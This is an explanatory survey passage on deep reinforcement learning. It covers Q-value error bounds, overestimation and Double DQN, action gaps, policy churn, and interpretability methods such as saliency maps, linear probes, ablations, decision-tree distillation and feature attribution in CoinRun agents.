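The agent discounts the estimated value of the state each action leads to, so its estimate for each action is off by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. The action it picks is therefore at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. If it makes the worst such mistake at every step, the losses add up to $2\gamma\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots)$, which equals the bound $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value doesn't discount the error, so the same argument gives $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

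The wall maze shows that the worst case can happen. Suppose the estimate of V is 0.02657 too high at the start and 0.02657 too low in the cell above. Both cells now have an estimated value of 0.505, so walking into the wall looks as good as going up. An agent that breaks the tie the wrong way stays where it is, faces the same estimates again and never leaves. It loses the full 0.478, the most the bound allows.

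The bound is usually far too pessimistic. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of only 0.01, it allows a loss of 1.98, although no policy in such a maze can lose more than 1. The bound uses the largest error in any state, including states the agent never visits, and assumes that errors of this size favor the wrong action at every step. It also leaves out the action gap, even though the agent makes no mistake in a state where the gap is wide enough. *Upper bounds on policy loss*, a set of online notes from 2023, also describes the bound as probably loose.

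### Why taking a maximum inflates values

Errors also distort the targets for later training. In Q-learning, the target for one state includes the highest estimated action value in the next state. Suppose two actions in that next state are both worth 1, and the network estimates them at 1.1 and 0.9. The errors average zero, but the target uses 1.1, because taking the maximum favors estimates that are too high.

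This happens whatever the source of the errors, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. If $m$ actions have the same true value and their errors sum to zero, the maximum is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, where $C$ is the mean squared error. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the expected excess is

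$$\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

This is 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for the 18 actions of the full Atari controller.

An inflated target raises the estimate for the preceding state, which then inflates the target for the state before that. The agent's choices would not change if all values rose equally, but the inflation varies with the size of the errors and how close the actions are in value. It can therefore make a poorly explored part of the environment look better than a familiar one.

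Double Q-learning uses two value functions, one to pick the action and the other to evaluate it:

$$y_1 = r + \gamma\, Q_2\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\big)$$

If $Q_1$ favors an action because of a chance error, $Q_2$ is less likely to have the same error. Double DQN, the version by van Hasselt and colleagues, picks the action with the current weights and evaluates it with the older copy that a deep Q-network already keeps for its targets, so it doesn't train a second network.

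van Hasselt and colleagues found that the original deep Q-network overestimated values in all 49 Atari games they examined. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates took off. Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. Some games got worse, however, and the score in Centipede fell from 63% to 21%. In Pong, the original network played optimally despite overestimating slightly.

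The older copy resembles the current network, so the two share many errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated action values in 56 of 57 games. They trained two Q-functions that shared hidden layers but learned from different batches, each supplying the other's targets. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47. The average score over the middle half of the results rose by 31%.

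Reducing overestimation further did not improve play further. With two entirely separate networks, estimates were often too low and the gain was 23%. Giving each of these networks its own store of experience lowered the estimates further and substantially hurt performance. A more accurate value function does not necessarily lead to better actions, as a 2026 result on value functions for many goals also shows.

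### Making the gap wider

The optimal Q-value of walking into the wall, 0.430, is the expected return if the agent does so once and then takes the right path. But an agent that walks into the wall because it acts greedily on fixed estimates will keep doing so, since it stays in the same place, and its actual return is 0.

Bellemare and colleagues therefore changed the Bellman equation so that an action that leaves the state unchanged is valued as if the agent will repeat it. In the maze, the value of walking into the wall drops to 0 and the gap grows from 0.048 to 0.478, while the value of the best action stays the same. On the bicycle task, early policies from the ordinary equation circled the goal forever, whereas the modified equation soon produced policies that reached it.

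This version needs to recognise when a state has repeated, which is impractical with pixels. A more general method, advantage learning, goes back to Baird (1999). It subtracts part of the current gap from the usual target $y$:

$$y_{\text{AL}} = y - \beta\,\big[\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\beta$ is at least 0 and less than 1. The bracket is zero for the action that currently looks best, so only the other actions lose value. With exact values, the final gap is $1/(1-\beta)$ times the original. A $\beta$ of 0.5 would double the gap in the maze to 0.096.

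Bellemare and colleagues used advantage learning to train deep Q-networks on 60 Atari games, with ten runs per game. Advantage learning did significantly better than the ordinary target on 37 games and worse on one. The median improvement was 8.4% and the mean 27.0%. In an episode of Space Invaders, the gaps between action values were much wider, and the value estimates were lower and more realistic. The method may therefore help partly by reducing overestimation, which is strongest when Q-values are close together.

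Small gaps between action values do not by themselves explain bad choices. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) studied a chain of 50 states with rewards only at its ends. Low discount factors, which make the gaps tiny in states far from a reward, caused no trouble when values were stored in a table but made linear approximations fail. Multiplying all rewards by 100 made every gap 100 times as large but did not help. Performance also did not suffer when 100 was added to every action value, which made the gaps much smaller relative to the values.

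They propose that the problem is how much the gaps differ between states. By the formula above, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a wasted step lowers the return about 175 times as much next to the goal as it does 50 steps away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the ratio is only 1.6. An approximation that shares weights between states has to get both the large and the small gaps right.

Taking logarithms makes the gaps equal, because $\ln\gamma^{n-1} - \ln\gamma^n = -\ln\gamma$ at every distance. With low discount factors, agents that learned values on a logarithmic scale performed much better than agents that learned them on the ordinary scale. This supports the explanation, although the change of scale also affects which errors training penalises most.

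### Policy churn

During training the estimates keep moving, and with them the greedy action. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how much the policy changes from one update to the next. For a single state, they used the amount of probability that moves between actions:

$$W(\pi,\pi'\,|\,s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a|s) - \pi'(a|s)\big|$$

For greedy policies, this is 1 if the action changes and 0 if it doesn't, so its average over states from the agent's memory is the share of those states in which the greedy action changed.

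On 15 Atari games with three runs each, a single update on only 32 transitions changed Double DQN's greedy action in about 9% of states. For R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network and batches of 2,560 observations, the figure was about 6%. If each update changes the greedy action in about 10% of states, ten million updates change it about a million times in the average state.

Most of this change does not improve the policy. Late in training, when scores had stopped rising, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update, even in Pong, where play was arguably optimal. In R2D2, policies 100 updates apart generally differed only slightly more than policies 20 updates apart, which suggests that the greedy action keeps switching in the same group of states.

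Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the deep Q-network, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The measured figure was about one, but the median answer was 1,000, and answers ranged from one to a million.

To find the cause, they trained Double DQN normally for 50 million frames on five games and then changed one part of the setup at a time:

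| Change | Effect on churn |
|---|---|
| Collect data with a frozen policy | Remained high |
| Also replace the moving targets with recorded returns | Remained similar |
| Train only the last layer, so that learning is linear | Fell dramatically |

In a separate experiment, advantage learning widened the action gaps and substantially reduced churn. Interchangeable actions were not the main cause of churn. When Schaul and colleagues gave R2D2 three copies of every action, the switches in the greedy action did not concentrate among the copies.

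"The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" concludes that churn, the rapid change of an agent's greedy actions during training, needs both a deep network, in which each update can affect every state, and noisy updates. When the two highest action values in a state are close, such an update can easily change which action is greedy. This also explains how an agent can play well while its policy keeps changing. In Catch, a small game in which a paddle catches a falling ball, churn late in training was concentrated in states where the top actions had equal values, because several moves are equally good while the ball is still high up. In states where the choice of action mattered, the greedy action changed less and less often.

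### Does churn help the agent explore?

Churn makes an agent try different actions even if it always acts greedily. Random exploration usually adds isolated odd actions, which the next greedy action may undo. A change in the network can instead alter the agent's choices over several steps, mostly among actions that already have high estimated values.

Schaul and colleagues tested this by setting the exploration rate to 0 after the first 2% of training. Double DQN still performed well in many Atari games. They then removed most of the churn from the agent's behavior by letting it act with the older copy of the network, which changed only every 7,500 updates. This sometimes lowered scores when the agent still took some random actions, and performance collapsed in most games when it took none.

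Churn can replace random exploration in this setting, but agents have far more churn than they need. Refreshing the acting network only about once every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit. Advantage learning, which reduces churn, scored higher than ordinary double Q-learning even without random actions. R2D2 was less robust, and its exploration seemed to suffer in about half the games without random actions. Schaul and colleagues suggest that this is partly because R2D2 had no initial period of random play and went through only about 10,000 networks, compared with ten million for Double DQN.

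### How value churn and policy churn feed each other

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define churn as the change in a network's outputs for inputs outside the current training batch. In an agent with separate actor and critic networks, churn occurs in both. An update to the critic changes Q-values in states outside the batch, so the actor's next update may push the policy toward different actions there. The actor's update in turn changes its actions in other states, and the critic uses the values of those actions in its targets. The resulting errors can build up over many updates.

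PPO's clipping applies only to the states in the batch, so an update can still push action probabilities past the clipping limit in other states, including ones the algorithm has already updated.

Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states and penalises changes in the network's outputs on it. For the critic, the extra loss is

$$L_{\text{QC}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(s,a)\in B}\big(Q_{\theta_t}(s,a) - Q_{\theta_{t-1}}(s,a)\big)^2$$

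where $B$ is the second batch and $\theta_{t-1}$ are the weights before the last update. A similar term penalises changes in the policy.

CHAIN reduced churn and improved the scores of Double DQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and of PPO on most of the simulated robot tasks. In two other actor-critic algorithms, TD3 and SAC, stabilizing the actor often helped, while stabilizing the critic helped only slightly. Tang and Berseth suggest this is because the actor directly controls behavior and the critic's targets already come from a slowly changing copy of the critic.

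The gains were large with wider PPO networks, which also increased policy churn. The table gives average returns over six runs of ten million steps.

| Agent | Ant | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard width | 2,238 | 1,620 | 3,317 |
| PPO, four times wider | 3,014 | 2,998 | 3,795 |
| PPO with CHAIN, four times wider | 4,917 | 4,831 | 4,668 |

These gains are consistent with the exploration results because CHAIN reduces churn without eliminating it, and a small fraction of the usual churn is enough for exploration.

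*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) traces a lasting mistake by PPO in a gridworld experiment to value churn. The best route leads through a bottom room, but PPO learned to avoid that room because its value network generalised wrongly between rooms. Even when random disturbances pushed the agent close to the bottom route, it headed back toward the top rooms. Its value estimates seemed to recover only because the agent had stopped visiting the states where they were wrong. A variant called SV-PPO, which evaluates a fixed policy for longer before changing it, overestimated values less and found the best route.

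Another approach is to make the policy less sensitive to small differences in value. A softmax policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, and a higher temperature $\tau$ makes the probabilities more even. If the agent in the wall maze chooses only between "up" and "right", with $\tau = 0.1$, the true values give "up" a probability of 62%. The faulty estimates from earlier, 0.453 and 0.455, lower it to 49%. Under a greedy policy, the same errors lower it from 100% to 0%. However, the softmax agent chooses the worse action more than a third of the time even when its values are exact.

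Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to make separate training runs produce similar policies. They proved that if two runs share a temperature of at least their largest disagreement in Q divided by a constant $\kappa$, the KL divergence between their policies, a standard measure of difference, is at most $2\kappa$. Since one run has no access to another's values, their method, QED, trains two critics and raises the temperature in states where the critics disagree. On 18 continuous-control tasks, QED reduced the divergence between runs by up to a factor of 100 and the variance of returns by about half, but learning was somewhat slower. The two critics also learn from the same data, so they can make the same mistake, in which case the temperature stays low and the agent acts on the mistake.

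## How do researchers find out what a policy or value network responds to?

A network's output doesn't show which parts of the observation produced it. An agent that moves right in Ninja may be responding to the platform, the bombs or the background colour, and its score on the training levels could be the same in each case.

Researchers can record a network's activations, the numbers its internal units output, while the agent plays. They can also change the observation or the activations and see whether the output changes, or copy the policy into rules short enough to read. Recordings help researchers form hypotheses, but testing them usually requires changing the observation or the activations, because many things in a game happen together.

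### Mapping activations in two dimensions

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded 120,000 states of play in each of three Atari games for *Graying the black box*, an early study of deep Q-networks. For each state they stored the 512 activations of the last hidden layer and the network's value estimate. They compressed the 512 activations to 50 numbers and used t-SNE to place each state as a point on a plane. This method assigns every pair of states a probability of being neighbours, based on how similar their activations are, and arranges the points so that distances on the plane give similar probabilities.

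Zahavy and colleagues then coloured the points by features of the game, such as the position of the ball, and looked for what the states in each cluster had in common.

- **Breakout:** The player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. In three clusters, the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the bricks, and it stayed in these clusters until the tunnel was finished. The value estimate rose as the tunnel neared completion. A bug sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel, and these states had their own cluster with high values. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the representation reflected the dynamics of the game as well as its pixels.
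- **Seaquest:** A submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for air. The clusters separated states by oxygen level and by whether the submarine carried a diver. But value estimates did not rise when a diver was available or on board, and the agent never collected more than two, although the large reward requires six.
- **Pacman:** The agent collected the four bonus bricks in a fixed order and at particular times, which suggests a policy based on location. Screens with a bonus box worth 100 points had lower values than others. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this to reward clipping, which makes the box worth no more than an ordinary brick.

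Zahavy and colleagues also built a simplified decision process from each map. Each cluster becomes one state, and each move between clusters becomes a "skill" that may last many steps. The algorithm clusters the original states by their two map coordinates and value estimate, and also considers the states just before and after each one so that clusters contain continuous stretches of play. The researchers then used the transitions in the recordings to estimate each skill's probability, average length and reward. They tried 15 to 25 clusters and chose the model that did best on four criteria, such as having few different exits from each cluster. None of 10,000 models with random clusters did better.

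In Breakout, the automatic clusters agreed with the ones the researchers had identified by hand. The values computed from the simplified process were also close to the network's estimates, but this is a weak test because those estimates had helped define the clusters. For a stronger test, the researchers built the process from 100 episodes and checked it on 60 new ones. They flagged an episode once its transitions looked more like those of low-scoring episodes than those of high-scoring ones. The unflagged episodes scored 36% above the overall average in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. The clusters helped predict when the agent would do badly, though only slightly in Pacman.

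### What a two-dimensional map can hide

A t-SNE map can make weak clusters look strong. The method computes the probability that state $j$ is a neighbour of state $i$ as

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them and $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, so the map stays the same. Suppose squared distances are 1 within clusters and 4 between them, which makes the clusters twice as far apart as they are wide. Adding 100 gives 101 and 104. The clusters are now only 1.5% farther apart than they are wide, but the map still shows them as clearly separate.

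Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that even a perfectly clustered map can come from data with almost no clustering. They also proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, and found that adding a single point to high-dimensional data can destroy the clusters on the map.

The clusters in the Atari games have some independent support, since they match oxygen levels and stages of play, which were not inputs to t-SNE. The gaps between the clusters are weak evidence of how sharply the network separates these situations. The simplified decision process has the same weakness, because its clustering algorithm used map coordinates.

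### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the observation to show which pixels affect the output most. One method computes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. Another blurs a small patch around each position and measures how far the actor's outputs move:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\pi(I) - \pi(I'_{ij})\big\|^2$$

Here $I$ is the original image and $I'_{ij}$ is the image blurred around position $(i,j)$. The same formula works for a critic, with $V$ in place of $\pi$. Other methods mask whole objects or display the weights of an attention mechanism built into the network.

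A saliency map shows where the network is sensitive, but not what concept the network has learned or how it uses that concept. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Zahavy and colleagues, for example, claimed that their Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues called this unfalsifiable because it is unclear what observation would count against "misunderstanding". A testable version might be that the agent fires as often at a diver as at an enemy in the same position.

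### Changing the game

Blurring part of a screen often produces an image that could never occur in the game. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game and rendered the new screen from it. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that allows such changes, to test three explanations suggested by saliency maps for agents trained with A2C, an actor-critic method.

The first explanation, based on the tunnel's high salience, was that a Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels in the bricks. If so, moving the tunnel sideways should move the bright area on the saliency map with it. But the tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right, and mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not produce a mirrored map. These results contradict the general explanation, though the agent may still have learned something about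 tunnels in familiar places.

The second concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The agent might have been using the score to guide where it went next. Atrey and colleagues fixed the displayed score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. The agent collected less reward, usually because it died early, so the saliency map had correctly marked the score as important to its behavior. But saliency on the score stayed almost the same whether the agent's performance fell a little or a lot, so the map did not show what role the score played.

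The third explanation was that the Amidar agent avoided enemies by noticing when they were close. The researchers had thought that enemies were more salient when they were near the player, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency. Moving enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency either.

These tests cover two games and one training method. They also assume that if an agent has learned a concept, its saliency will be similar wherever the concept appears, which may not hold if the best action depends on the concept's location. Even so, they support Atrey and colleagues' conclusion that saliency maps are better for suggesting explanations than for establishing them.

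Saliency maps can also help find programming errors. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) describes a Seaquest agent whose network computed state value and advantage in separate streams. The agent scored more than 3,000 points, similar to a comparable network, so nothing seemed wrong. But gradient maps showed a sensible pattern for the advantage stream and a chaotic one for the value stream, which led the researchers to find two mistakes in how they had connected the layers.

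### Dividing the credit among inputs

Attribution methods give each input feature a share of the credit for an output. A popular choice is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

Suppose an actor gives "brake" a probability of 0.2 when neither of two features is known, 0.6 when only the first is known, 0.4 when only the second is known and 1.0 when both are. The first feature adds 0.4 if it is revealed first and 0.6 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The second feature adds 0.2 if revealed first and 0.4 if revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.2 to 1.0.

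A network always needs a complete input, so researchers must decide what to use in place of the features they treat as unknown. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, warn that masking a feature can create an unrealistic state and an unreliable attribution. They instead average the network's output over states the agent visits that share the known features' values. This keeps the inputs realistic but can give credit to a feature the network ignores. For example, if a red background always appears with a bomb, knowing the background changes the expected output even when the network responds only to the bomb.

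### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a network's activations contain a concept. The researcher records activations in many states, labels each state (such as "an enemy is nearby" or "no enemy is nearby") and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. The network does not change. The test states should come from levels the probe did not train on, because neighbouring frames of the same episode are almost identical.

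A probe's high accuracy means little without a baseline on the raw observation. In an image of the wall maze, a linear classifier can tell whether the agent is in the left column by adding up the relevant pixels, so a probe that reads this from the activations with 100% accuracy doesn't show that the network computed anything. If a probe reached 70% on the pixels and 95% on the activations, the network would have made the concept easier to read. An untrained network of the same design is another baseline, since random layers can also make some concepts easier to read.

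A probe may find a concept that has no effect on the network's output. Suppose a layer has two activations, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the next layer computes $3z_1 + 0z_2$. If $z_2$ records how many enemies are on the screen, a probe will find the number, but changing $z_2$ will never change the action. Real networks also carry information their task doesn't require. For example, the separate actors that Garcin and colleagues studied kept most of the available information about value, even though they weren't trained to predict it.

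A failed probe is not conclusive either, because the network may store the concept in a form that no linear classifier can read.

### Editing activations

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing the activations that carry it. The simplest change, ablation, sets some units to zero. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) ablated units in actor networks with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, trained on three control tasks. They switched off blocks of neighbouring units, from 5% to 90% of a layer, and measured the return.

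On average, larger ablations did more harm, but the effect depended strongly on the task and layer. Removing 30% of the first layer made no difference when the agent only had to balance a pole on a cart. In the two tasks where it first had to swing a pole or pendulum upright, most ablations of this size lowered the return, though some did nothing and a few raised it. Ablating the second layer did the most damage in the two tasks with a cart.

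Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing the pole up and the second how to control the cart. The pattern fits this explanation, but it comes from only three tasks, and other differences between the tasks could explain it. If ablating units has no effect, that doesn't prove they are useless, because other units may hold the same information.

An edit can also put the network into an internal state that no observation would produce. Suppose two units nearly always have the same activation. Setting one to 1 and the other to −1 may give each unit a normal value, but the later layers never received that combination in training, so their response may reveal little about how the network normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that a wide range of editing methods often produce such states.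 These states can be harmless, or they can make the result misleading.

One check is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an edited activation vector $a$ lies from the normal average $\mu$, taking into account how the units vary together:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the normal activations. If the two units have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.99, the normal combination (1, 1) is at a distance of about 1, while (1, −1) is at about 14. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score the answers of language models, flags edits with a distance above 2. It treats a flagged edit as potentially misleading if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. The distance threshold needs adjusting for large layers, because normal activations also lie farther from the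 mean when there are more units.

Copying activations from another real state is usually safer than setting them to zero or multiplying them. But if the researcher copies the activations of only some units, the resulting combination may still be new to the network.

### Generating states that provoke a response

Researchers can search for states that produce a chosen response, instead of explaining the response to a given state. Directly adjusting pixels to maximise an output works for some image classifiers. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) tried this on game-playing agents, but the resulting images looked nothing like the game.

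Researchers trained a second network on 10,000 frames of the agent's play to generate realistic screens from a list of 100 numbers. The training rewarded accurate reconstruction, especially of the pixels to which the agent was sensitive, and penalised reconstructions that changed the agent's outputs. They could then adjust the numbers to find, for example, a screen with a high Q-value for moving left, a low value for every action, or a large difference between the best and worst actions.

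Researchers checked the generator by letting agents play from reconstructed screens. The score in Pong stayed at 14, whereas a standard generator that often left out the small ball reduced it to −8. In Q*bert the score fell from 64 to 31, so the reconstructions were missing something that mattered for play.

Rupprecht and colleagues generated Seaquest screens that maximised the Q-value of each action in turn. Many showed the submarine almost out of oxygen, when the only sensible action is "up", even if the Q-value being maximised was for a different action. A high Q-value for one action doesn't prove that the agent would take it, since another action may have a higher value, so the researchers watched the agent play. They found that it died mainly from suffocation rather than collisions.

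The researchers also trained an agent in a driving simulator where pedestrians crossed carefully. None of 16 generated scenes with low expected return showed the car about to hit a person, possibly only because the generator had seen too few such scenes to produce one. But when the researchers tested the agent among pedestrians who crossed while looking at their phones, it ran them over.

### Copying a policy into readable rules

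Policy distillation trains a simple model to imitate a network. The researcher lets the agent play, records each state and the action the agent chose, and fits a simple model to these records. The model might be a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. Its fidelity is the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the network, preferably measured on states not used to fit the model.

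A copy with high fidelity, meaning it usually chooses the same action as the original network, can still play badly. Qian and colleagues copied a deep Q-network that landed a simulated spacecraft. A decision tree chose the same action as the network in 78.0% of states but earned 45.6% of its return, while a logistic regression matched it in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4%. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) had found a similar mismatch in Atari games, where one copy with 82.9% fidelity played badly and another with 54.7% outscored the original.

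Fidelity is the share of states in which the copy chooses the same action as the original policy. It gives every state equal weight, although a wrong action barely matters in some states and ends the episode in others. Mistakes also lead the copy into states that the original rarely visited, where the copy had few examples to learn from. A copy that plays much better than the original does not describe it accurately either.

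Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, address the first problem with advantages. Their method fits a linear policy that stays close to the original but gives more weight to choices that matter for the return. On a pendulum task with 100 actions, many of them equivalent, it achieved higher and more consistent returns than plain imitation. In a task where a car has to build up momentum to leave a valley, small errors mattered less and plain imitation was enough. They also copied a trading agent made of boosted decision trees rather than a neural network. The copy followed a single rule, which was to buy when buyers offer more volume than sellers at the best price level and to sell short in the opposite case. The simulation had no transaction costs, so the rule might not be profitable in a real market.

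A decision tree that copies a network can also be too large to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees with about 1,800 decision points per agent, or 4,200 in a deeper version. A computer can check such a tree, but a person can hardly follow it as a whole. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes branches and measures readability by the number of end points. Even a short rule can be hard to interpret. In the Atari experiments of Qian and colleagues, the trees test conditions such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but a separate network computes that feature from the screen, so it is unclear what the feature represents.

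### A policy that is readable from the start

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, avoid the copying step. Their method, SYMPOL, uses PPO to train a decision tree as the actor, with an ordinary neural network as the critic. The tree's rules are the policy itself, so there is no need to check how faithfully they copy a network. The table gives average returns over 25 test episodes, where higher is better.

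| Task | Neural network | Tree copied from a network | SYMPOL tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −191 | −854 | −323 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 241 | −150 | −57 |

The copied trees averaged 292 nodes, and the SYMPOL trees averaged about 50. SYMPOL lost less performance than copying did, but it still did far worse than a neural network on the landing task.

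Marton and colleagues also trained a SYMPOL tree on DistShift, a small grid world in which the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The tree solved the task consistently. Under its rules, the agent kept an empty space on its left, which in this layout meant following the wall, and avoided stepping into lava. The agent could reach the goal this way without looking for it because the goal was always in the same corner.

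The tree's rules implied that the agent would fail if the layout changed, and it did get stuck when the researchers moved the goal and the lava. Neural policies failed in the same way, but the problem had not been visible in their weights. After the researchers retrained the tree with the goal and lava in random positions, it contained rules for recognising the goal and moving onto it, and it solved the new layouts. Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), presents the same case. The rules were easy to read partly because the observations in this grid world already identify walls, lava and the goal. A tree working from pixels would first have to recognise them.

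## What does a trained value function know about its environment?

Training optimizes a critic only to predict return, so the critic has to respond to whatever affects return, such as hazards, tools and supplies. Researchers have found such responses in two games, CoinRun and Crafter, but disagree about whether these responses amount to a model of the environment. A critic might give a high value to a screen with a coin because coins usually come just before a reward, or because it computes where the agent's next steps will lead. On most screens, both methods would produce the same value.

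### Attributing value to objects on the screen

The first detailed account of what a critic responds to was published in 2020 and covered a PPO agent trained on CoinRun. In this game the agent runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. The agent trained for about 2 billion steps on randomly generated levels. It had no memory and received one 64 × 64 image at a time, with its velocity drawn in a corner. A single network with five convolutional layers produced both the policy and the value. Since the coin gives the only reward, the value is in effect the discounted probability of finishing the level.

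To find out what raised or lowered the value, the researchers used a method called integrated gradients on the third convolutional layer, where the features were easiest to read. If $a$ is the list of activations in that layer and $F(a)$ is the value the rest of the network computes from them, the credit for activation $a_i$ is

$$a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha a)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

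The credits add up to $F(a) - F(0)$, the difference between the value of this screen and the value with all activations at zero. An ordinary gradient can miss part of this difference. Suppose the value rises one for one with an activation up to 1 and then stays flat. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, but the integral includes the earlier rise and gives the activation a credit of 1.

The layer has 32 channels at every position on the screen. The researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation to summarise the credits from a few thousand observations as a handful of directions, most of them each close to a single channel. They then looked at the image patches that activated each direction most. Some directions responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the value, and buzzsaws and enemies usually lowered it.

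The signs were sometimes unexpected. In one observation, the buzzsaw direction raised the value at one position and lowered it at the next. The researchers' best guess was that this happens because some features nearly always occur together. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level (which also matters for CoinRun agents that pursue the wrong goal). If reaching the end should raise the value by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. A negative credit therefore doesn't prove that an object is bad for the agent.

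### Tracing errors and removing a feature

The agent failed about one level in 200. The failures the researchers picked out often resulted from the agent's lack of memory combined with an unlucky random action. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared, the agent was in mid-air and could not avoid it.

They also looked for steps with unusually high or low advantage estimates, which can mean that the critic was wrong. At one point the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. At another point it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the crouching grey-blue agent activated the buzzsaw feature. Both errors were too brief to change what the agent did.

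To test their reading of the features, the researchers edited the network's weights. If $v$ is the direction for buzzsaws, multiplying the activations by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\|v\|^2}$$

removes that direction before the next layer can use it. They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had hit when it failed.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
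|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mostly affected the hazard it targeted. Collisions with right-moving enemies may have risen because enemies can turn around. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it hit them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited network still had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

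This is much stronger evidence than a heat map, but it applies more to the policy than to the critic. The edited layer feeds both outputs, and the researchers measured collisions, which depend on the actions.

### Readable features and the variety of levels

CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, and the readable features detected objects. Earlier layers seemed to hold memorised colour patterns, and later layers held mixtures that were hard to decipher. These findings led to the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network will usually develop readable features for one aspect of a game, such as its objects, if and only if that aspect varies enough during training. Without variety, a network can do well in training without features that work in new situations.

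They trained two agents on each of seven sets of levels, and two researchers judged how many of each network's features were interpretable. The table gives averages over the two agents, and the last column also averages over the two judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
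| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

When the network was trained on 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised the number of steps left, and its features responded mainly to irrelevant background objects. Raileanu and Fergus found the same smooth rise in the game Ninja a year later.

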